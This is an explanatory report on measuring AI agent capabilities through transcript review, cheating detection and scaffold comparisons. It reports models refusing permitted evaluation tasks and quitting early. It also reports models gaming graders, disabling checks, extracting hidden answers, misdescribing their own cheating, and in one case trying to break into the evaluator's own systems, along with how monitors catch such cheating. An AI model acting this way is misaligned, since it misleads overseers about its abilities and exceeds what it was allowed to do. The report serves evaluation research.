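The UK's AISI searched transcripts on a much larger scale in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025. The study covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The models came from two developers, A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI numbered each developer's models from oldest to newest, so B1 is the oldest from developer B and B5 the newest.

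Every model ran in the same simple ReAct agent, which had a command line, Python, two tools for taking apart compiled programs and a tool for submitting the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded its context limit or used 2.5 million tokens. The agent could submit any number of wrong flags. Whenever the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

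The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. To check whether such scores reflected what the models could do, AISI's researchers read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They also measured the length and composition of the transcripts, searched for particular phrases, and used another model to look for statements such as "the task can't be solved".

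Model B4 had the most serious problem. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were apologies and refusals. B4 usually put the refusal into the tool for submitting flags. The harness treated it as a wrong answer and asked B4 to continue, which led to another refusal. B4 called this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. These runs counted as failures to hack the target in the pass rate, although B4 had never tried.

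How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on whether they were spread across tasks or concentrated on a few. If B4 would solve a task on one attempt in five, refusing three of ten attempts lowers its chance of solving the task at least once only from 89% to 79%, while refusing all ten lowers it to zero. A 30% refusal rate could therefore lose B4 a few tasks or close to a third of them. In a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven, which suggests that its refusals were concentrated on certain tasks.

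Other models started work and then gave up. In AISI's sample of unsolved tasks, 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do next. One run by B2 ended with thanks and a goodbye. These three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the work, reports a rate below 50% for two agents. Each reply without a tool call led to another prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context. AISI thought better prompts might help.

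AISI also found that two of developer A's models, A3 and A4, hardly used their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. AISI had set reasoning to "high" and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. It is unclear from the transcripts whether the setting failed or whether it worked and the models still used little reasoning. If it failed, the scores could understate both models' capabilities, and a reader couldn't tell this from the pass rates alone.

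AISI did not fix the faults and rerun the tests, so it can't say how many more tasks the models would have solved. It says only that B4 "may have achieved a much higher pass rate". It may also have missed some faults, because the model that scanned for statements read one message at a time and had no access to tool calls or reasoning, and AISI ran those scans on only a subset of the transcripts. Scanning 90 failed transcripts cost about £300, so the same scans on all 6,390 would have cost roughly £21,000, or somewhat less because successful runs tend to be shorter.

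METR's review was smaller, but it also tried to fix some of the failed runs. AISI's review is better evidence of how badly a single fault can distort one model's result. AISI now recommends that evaluators look for evidence against their own results, check them by more than one method and publish the checks. B4 shows the value of using several methods, because its refusals stood out in a simple count of messages. This problem may also be shrinking in newer models, since A4 and B5 almost never gave up in the sample of unsolved tasks. But B5 still refused outright in about 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

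### Why evaluators must check successes too

METR's GPT-4o review covered only failed runs, and AISI's researchers also began by reading failures. This is a sensible way to look for missed ability, but it biases the score upwards because every correction to a failed run raises it. Suppose four of the earlier agent's 40 successes in 100 runs were lucky guesses or cheats. A reviewer who reads only the failures and reclassifies 12 of them as successes reports 52%, while one who reads every run reports 48%. If 12 of the successes had been false instead of four, the original 40% would have been right, and reviewing only the failures would have made the score less accurate.

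A simple check can catch some false successes. AISI looked for runs where the model wrote fewer than two messages, which would have suggested a correct guess or a broken scorer, and found none. Cheating is harder to detect, because a cheating agent may work for a long time and submit an answer that the scorer marks correct.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched for cheating in transcripts that CAISI, the American testing body, had kept from earlier tests. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the test checks, in a way that makes the result invalid. In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

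| Test | What agents did | Runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: puzzles from past hacking competitions | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | Looked up how a newer version of the software had fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code, or wrote code that worked only for the test cases | 0.2% |
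| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version: known security flaws | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent random data continuously until the server stopped responding. The scorer accepted this because it checked only whether the server had stopped.

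These percentages are small except on CVE-Bench, but they are averages over several models. According to CAISI, o4-mini, one of five models tested, accounted for all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, or 1% of its 498 runs. A difference of that size could matter in a close comparison. Evaluators can also expose answers by accident. CAISI left the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file, where agents found it.

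Failed attempts at cheating were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on Cybench at least once, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores those files before scoring. Failed attempts may lower the score slightly by using up tokens that the agent could have used on the task.

### How evaluators look for cheating

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models search them first. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system. Three models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test, examples of what does and does not count, the official score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat.

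When the reviewing models weren't given the intended solution, they marked many legitimate answers as cheating, because designers of hacking puzzles hide flags in strange places. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too much and narrowing its instructions as people correct it, since a false alarm is easier to notice than a missed cheat. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI has since contributed these lessons to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators.

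AISI built a similar monitor for its hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The agents searched for solutions online, attacked systems that were not part of the task and probed the test software for answers. AISI's figures include failed attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with CAISI's percentages for successful cheating.

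A broken task can encourage cheating. AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. An evaluator who checked only the score would have seen an ordinary failure. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

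Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have studied the same situation by deliberately making impossible versions of common tests. According to NIST's *Background*, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI, however, found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating. The two results may be compatible, since a capable model has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve honestly, and most of AISI's tasks presumably had a solution. AISI thinks the rate of attempted cheating depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

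Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes described a prohibited action as permitted. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results include no successful cheats. This assurance is useful, but it can't cover cheating that both the monitor and the reader missed.

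### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In most of CAISI's tests, discarding the cheats would hardly have changed the score. But by June 2026, METR had tested a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result on its time-horizon suite depended on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct agent. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol included code in some intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

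METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. The fitted curve explains how this can happen. If b = 1, an agent with success rate p on tasks of length t has a horizon of

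h = t × p / (1 − p)

Suppose an agent makes ten runs on 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and two fail. If the cheating runs count as failures, the success rate p is 40% and the horizon is about 11 hours. If they are left out, p is 67% (four of six) and the horizon is 32 hours. If they count as successes, p is 80% and the horizon is 64 hours. A real estimate uses tasks of many lengths, but METR has few very long tasks, so a small number of runs can have a large effect on the upper end.

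METR considers none of its three numbers a robust measurement. Counting the cheats as failures assumes the agent could not have done those tasks honestly, when it may have cheated because that was easier. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but is fair only if the agent would have done about as well on those runs as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, which is why the interval is so wide.

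Two of the three estimates are far above the suite's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, and the interval for the lowest, 11.3 hours, extends to 40 hours. All three also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. If some cheats went unnoticed and were counted as honest successes, even the lowest estimate may be too high.

An agent that cheats by extracting hidden source code has shown some skill at breaking into software, which matters in a test of dangerous abilities. It would make more sense to report this separately than to count it towards the time horizon, which is based on how long a person takes to solve the task as intended. If a task takes 20 hours to solve honestly and ten minutes to cheat on, a successful cheat is no evidence that the agent can do 20 hours' worth of engineering.

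METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it used scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence persuaded METR that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's scores, which an independent test is supposed to make unnecessary. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

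GPT-5.4 may have been an earlier and milder case. METR added the model to its time-horizon chart on 10 April 2026. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. These figures may be unreliable, because the article is AI-generated, attributes them to an unnamed observer and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. If they are correct, counting cheating as success slightly more than doubles GPT-5.4's horizon.

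METR usually flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then has several people review each one before deciding whether to change its score. This works well when there are few such runs. CAISI suggests that evaluators discard rule-breaking runs when they are rare and have an automatic judge mark them as failures when they are common. Neither discarding a run nor marking it as a failure shows what the agent would have done without cheating.

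### How prompts and task wording affect cheating

METR believes that the amount of cheating it sees depends partly on the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks. An agent told only to make the tests pass has less reason to avoid editing them than one explicitly told not to edit them. Two evaluators could therefore find different rates of cheating in the same model, and get different scores as a result.

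CAISI found that its own instructions were partly to blame. It had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench walkthroughs online, or that they had to use the specified security flaw on CVE-Bench. The old CVE-Bench prompt was also too strict, because it restricted agents to the files and information they had received and warned them that looking up public exploits would make them "fail the interview". Human security researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, and CAISI decided that agents should be able to do the same.

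The new prompt explicitly allows agents to download and inspect the source code, but not to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. It also warns that crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. CAISI says that clearer rules reduced false alarms from its review tool, but it gives no figure for their effect on cheating.

Measures against cheating can also cause underelicitation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits its hacking tests to installing software packages and visiting approved websites. Agents had used the internet legitimately to read documentation and consult FactorDB, a database that helps with some code-breaking tasks. A real attacker's agent would have these resources, so blocking too much reduces cheating but makes the score understate the threat. CAISI plans to keep checking what agents try to reach online and to adjust the limits.

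For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, the most informative response would be to fix the flaws it exploited, state the rules clearly and rerun the affected tasks. Evaluators would then have honest attempts to score, instead of having to assume how those attempts would have gone. This would also fit METR's approach to spurious failures, since cheating is often easy to recognise and a line in the prompt may reduce it. But the longest tasks are the most expensive to rerun, and AISI warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time for careful checks. Clear instructions may also not be enough, because AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

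## Experiments that change the agent and keep the model fixed

A reviewer who marks a failed run as fixable is predicting that a better agent would have succeeded. Researchers can test that prediction by running the same model in two agents on the same tasks. Any difference in score then comes from the agent or from chance. In these experiments, the differences have ranged from too small to measure to more than 40 percentage points.

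### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured two sources of improvement separately. One was OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions and uses tools. METR ran the raw version of GPT-4, its first public release and the June 2023 update in the same basic agent. The other source was METR's own work on the scaffold. For this, METR kept the June 2023 model and improved the agent in steps:

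| Scaffold | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Basic | Bash and Python, with actions written as plain text |
| Chat | OpenAI's message format and its syntax for calling tools |
| All tools | File editing, web browsing, vision, structured reasoning, adjusted prompts and more robust code |
| All tools plus reward model | Eight candidate actions at each step, with a second model choosing among them |

The second model, called a reward model, was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions.

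METR tested these agents on 195 tasks that it had not used for tuning. The tasks included programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, a small machine-learning experiment and questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that number of tokens, so the limit probably made little difference.

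The raw model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version solved 30%. This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's scaffolding raised the score from 30% to 38%. The increase was not statistically significant, but the scaffolding may still have helped. Each score had a margin of error of six points, so if the two margins are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

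METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction-following and basic agent skills before testing it. It concluded more tentatively that dramatic improvements are hard to find once the developer has done this competently. It was easy to make an agent worse, though, as two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, performed noticeably below METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

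METR said its estimates could be too high for two reasons. It had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and it kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of them. Choosing tasks this way exaggerates differences between agents. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so part of the rise from 5% to 30% may reflect a poor starting point.

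The estimates could also be too low. The tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 more for ordinary work than for hacking, which could leave more room for improvement in hacking. METR had no direct access to the model's weights and could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's public service. It also left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR said it still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

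### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

By 2026, companies had put far more work into coding agents than METR had put into its own, so some readers suspected that METR's time-horizon estimates were too low. METR tested this in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Scaffold | How the agent works |
|---|---|
| ReAct (METR's standard loop) | Takes an action, reads the result and repeats |
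| Triframe (METR) | Before each action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions and several rate the proposals; only the highest-rated action runs |
| Codex (OpenAI) | A loop like ReAct, with a better file editor and much longer prompts, which recommend to-do lists for long tasks |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A main loop that can start other agents to search code or plan, also with long prompts and to-do lists |

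METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary measurements suggested that ReAct and Triframe were the better METR scaffolds for these respective models. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR modified both products to show the agent how many tokens it had left and to retry requests to the model that timed out. It then read transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some of these, the scorer had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also checked for cheating.

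Neither product was clearly better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. The analyst draws tasks at random from the suite, returning each one before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some tasks may appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates both time horizons and repeats the process many times. If one agent is ahead in nearly every sample, its lead doesn't depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

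A share of 50.7% is close to an even split. The 14.5% for Codex means that Triframe was ahead in most samples, but a conventional test at the 5% level would require it to be ahead in about 97.5% of them. Neither share measures the size of the difference. An even split could mean that two agents' horizons are nearly identical, or that the measurement is too imprecise to separate them. METR's evidence makes a very large advantage for the products unlikely, but METR could easily have missed a modest one.

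The transcripts suggest that a good product such as Claude Code or Codex may not help in an unattended test because its users usually check in on the work, answer questions and correct mistakes. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a report offering to do more, although there was no user to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code realised at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A human user would probably have sent it back. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 several times used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

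METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result and ruled out one other explanation. It thinks better prompts to discourage giving up early could moderately help both products. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might also do better in Codex, although METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon.

Claude Code does seem to help on work closer to its purpose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% with the standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. This is weaker evidence than METR's controlled comparison, because the two setups may also have differed in their limits on steps or tokens.

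### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Starace (2026) found much larger differences after running five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions. The questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts per question, and Starace published the predictions and design before collecting the data.

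The three scaffolds were a standard ReAct loop and two that make the model plan. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, and then reviews the answer and either accepts it or continues. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt tells it to follow that plan. On the 86 harder questions (GAIA's Level 2), the accuracy was:

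| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap on these questions, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. On the 53 easier questions, its gap was only three points. The ranking also depends on the scaffold, since Opus is far behind GPT-5.5 in ReAct but ahead of it in the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

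ReAct agents made more tool calls than the others but were less accurate. On the harder questions, they averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about six for planner-then-executor agents. In attempts where a tool call failed, ReAct agents reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater agents and 51% for planner-then-executor agents.

Planning may not explain the improvement, because the ReAct agents also had different tools. They had a full web browser and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Opus scored almost the same in both planning scaffolds, so most of its 28-point gap could come from the search tool. The cause matters much more to an evaluator deciding what to fix than to one who only wants to know how far a score can rise, since choosing tools is part of elicitation.

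A software fault makes the gap uncertain too. It ended 314 attempts by the Claude models, all in the two planning scaffolds, and the table excludes them. Counting them as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. Excluding them may overstate the gap, because the fault occurred after the harness had removed old material from a long context, and long attempts are probably more common on hard questions. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A written plan may partly substitute for that mode, so planning could help these models less when people use them normally.

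### Matching models to harnesses

Newer models show large differences as well. In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, reported on 66 combinations of models, harnesses and tests. They ran five models in four harnesses that accept any model, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. These are the results for three of the models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

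| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | 7 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 18 |
| Developer's own | 31 | 35 | not tested |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trails it by 19 in PI. Some of this must be luck, because each agent had only one run per task. If five harnesses were equally good and each had an even chance on every task, the best would still beat the worst by about nine tasks through chance alone. GPT's range of seven tasks is therefore no evidence that its harness matters, but Claude's range of 17 is too wide to dismiss as chance.

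The transcripts explain some of the large differences. PI puts no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. GPT was affected less because it set its own limit on more than half of its commands. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model was Kimi, which kept sending an editing command without the text to insert.

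One image-editing task shows how much a time limit on commands can matter. Kimi ran a script that left the editing program waiting forever for more input. In PI, Kimi received no response and made no further progress before the task's 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the problem, checked the image and passed. Under METR's guidelines, the failure in PI would be spurious, because a time limit on commands would help on every task. Kimi's low score in PI also includes 25 runs that a fault at the model's provider cut short.

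Models often scored higher in another harness than in their own developer's. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three tests, but GPT never got its highest score in Codex. The most expensive setup wasn't always the best. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks.

Harnesses may matter less when an agent has several attempts. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, with three runs of each. All seven ran in Claude Code, and some also in other harnesses. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code gave more consistent results in their developers' own harnesses, but their best score out of three hardly changed. A poor harness may therefore lower an agent's average score by making it less reliable, without lowering what it can achieve on a good attempt.

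### The cost of a weak scaffold

Scaffolds also affect how much ability a given budget buys. *Just a wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues) analyses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's costs and scores for 18 models, most of which had run both in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the test. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The paper compares this saving to two years of progress in making models cheaper to run. An attacker with a fixed budget could then make about a hundred attempts instead of one.

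The benefit varied by model and test. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for the test and the price. That finding is less secure because most of the specialised scaffolds ran on only one test, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the test. Designers may also have fitted these scaffolds too closely to that test. The result also depends on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline, since a weak baseline would make the specialised scaffolds look better.

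One recommendation for measuring a model's maximum ability is to try several scaffolds and take the best result. This is sensible, but the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. An evaluator can avoid this by using the development set to choose a scaffold and then running only that one on the test set.

### Agents that stop too early

A scaffold can also affect how much of the available budget an agent uses. In one set of optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover what kind of poems a hidden judge scored highly. It wrote instructions for a smaller model, sent batches of the resulting poems to the judge, and used the scores to improve the instructions. Each score used part of a fixed budget. The larger the budget, the smaller the share Opus used before it submitted an answer.

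Two changes together roughly doubled the agent's final score. The first was a new prompt, which stated that near-perfect results were possible and advised the agent to keep testing different ideas. The second was a change to the scaffold, which replaced the agent with a fresh copy after each submission and gave the copy a summary and all the earlier results.

Simply demanding more effort worked badly. When the scaffold prompted the agent to keep working after every submission, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. When the scaffold kept each run open until the agent had used 95% of the budget, the agent used up the remainder by rescoring old instructions in large batches.

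Telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable was enough on its own to raise its score from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale. Whether an evaluator should include such a statement depends on the threat. People in a hacking competition know that every puzzle has a solution, so an agent taking the same test should know this too. Someone attacking a real server doesn't know whether it has a usable flaw, so an agent told that there is one has an advantage that a real attacker's agent would lack.

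### Second attempts by other teams

A second team's higher score shows what the first team missed only if the model and tasks are the same, and they often aren't.

The best-known case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. Its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2024) then reported that a fairly simple agent solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

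The jump from DeepMind's 29% to Palisade's 95% overstates what the agent contributed. Palisade used newer models, GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview for planning, and it allowed five attempts per puzzle. It also left out 15 puzzles, mostly because they depended on websites that no longer worked. If all 15 had counted as failures, Palisade's agent would still have solved 81 of 100.

Palisade's own tests allow a much fairer comparison, because they include several setups that used only GPT-4o:

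| Agent, using GPT-4o throughout | Attempts per puzzle | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode's original design | 1 | 26 |
| InterCode's original design | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's best design | 5 | 79 |

Palisade's agent solved nearly twice as many puzzles as the original agent, with half as many attempts. The original was limited to ten actions, showed the model only its last five steps, and cut the output of each command to 500 characters. Palisade's agent had up to 30 turns, the full history, more hacking tools, and a format that made invalid commands less likely. It also reasoned before each action and planned once along the way.

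No single change was responsible for most of the improvement. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the changes from the final agent one at a time, each removal reduced the number of puzzles it solved by two to eight. Removing the command format had the largest effect, and removing planning reduced the number by three.

Some of the score may come from memory, because the puzzles were public and agents occasionally gave answers that belonged to other puzzles. When Palisade told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, the agent got nine right, although seven of those puzzles looked easy enough to solve in a step or two. GPT-4o would have remembered the same answers in both designs, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 43 to 79.

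In a later paper, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) say the work took five weeks. They also compare GPT-4o's final score with an earlier score of 40%, which they attribute to GPT-4o but which was GPT-4's. GPT-4o started at 26 of 85, or about 30%.

Changing the agent produced a similar jump in scores on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's test of hacking skills. Meta had reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory flaw and 24% on a harder group of flaws. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% in Project Naptime.

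Petrov and Volkov also opened elicitation to anyone who wanted to compete. In March 2025, they ran a contest with 20 hacking challenges and $7,500 in prizes. They set the difficulty so that Palisade's InterCode agent would solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four other agents solved 19 each.

| Agent | Work on the agent | Solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 |
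| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | Standard product with a prompt for hacking contests | 19 |
| Palisade's InterCode agent | Five weeks, for the earlier test | 14 |

The contest shows that an experienced team can misjudge what its own agent will achieve and miss what others can achieve. Entrants chose their own models, so the results don't isolate the effect of scaffolds. They also can't show whether 500 hours of work produced a more capable agent than 17 hours did, because most of the leading agents solved almost everything.

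The agents' scores differed more in a harder competition a week later. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five, and its InterCode agent solved two. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that. A reader who saw only Palisade's results could have concluded that AI agents were poor at this kind of hacking.

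Open contests have practical problems too. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one it had not invited entered. An evaluator also couldn't give the public an unreleased model, so a contest before release would have to be limited to people the developer trusts.

Second attempts don't always use the same test. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) repeated KernelBench, which measures how well models write fast code for graphics processors. METR's quality checks removed 43 of the original tasks, according to *KernelBench v0.1* from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. Any difference between the old and new scores therefore reflects both better elicitation and better tasks.

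### Why the results differ

A rise from 5% to 30% is not the same improvement as one from 50% to 75%, though both are 25 points. Comparing the odds, meaning successes divided by failures, helps show the difference. In the time-horizon formula with b = 1, doubling the odds of success on tasks of a given length also doubles the horizon.

The comparison below adds figures from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that collected SWE-bench scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Where a study tested several agents, the comparison shows the lowest and highest scores.

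| Model and test | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's 2024 tasks, OpenAI's post-training | 5% | 30% | 8 |
| GPT-4, METR's 2024 tasks, METR's scaffolding | 30% | 38% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% | 93% | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 34% | 54% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, SWE-bench | 73% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 56% | 84% | 4 |
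| GPT-5.5, harder GAIA questions | 76% | 82% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 30% | 57% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49% | 60% | 1.6 |

These multiples are rough, and choosing the best and worst of several agents makes some of them too large. But they vary too much for a single correction to work for every test.

The size of the gain probably depends most on the quality of the first agent. The largest multiple comes from improving on InterCode's original design, which hid most of the output from the model and stopped after ten actions. METR's basic agent in 2024 was simple but had no comparable restrictions, and months of further work added much less. A large gain on a second attempt is therefore evidence that the first attempt was poor, and only indirect evidence of how far a careful evaluator's score falls short of what the model can do.

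A scaffold also adds less when the model has already been trained for agent work. GPT-4 gained far more from OpenAI's post-training than from METR's scaffolds, and SWE-bench scores vary less between scaffolds for the newer Claude models than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have trained models heavily for software work, so a plain scaffold may be enough for those tasks. But the results for Opus 4.7 on GAIA and Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench are good reasons not to assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

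The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. It makes little difference on questions that a model can answer in a couple of steps, as with Opus 4.7 on the easier GAIA questions, and more when the agent needs a particular tool or must recover from errors. The tests of most concern before a release, such as long attacks on computer networks, tend to require both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to bring out more hacking ability in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured.

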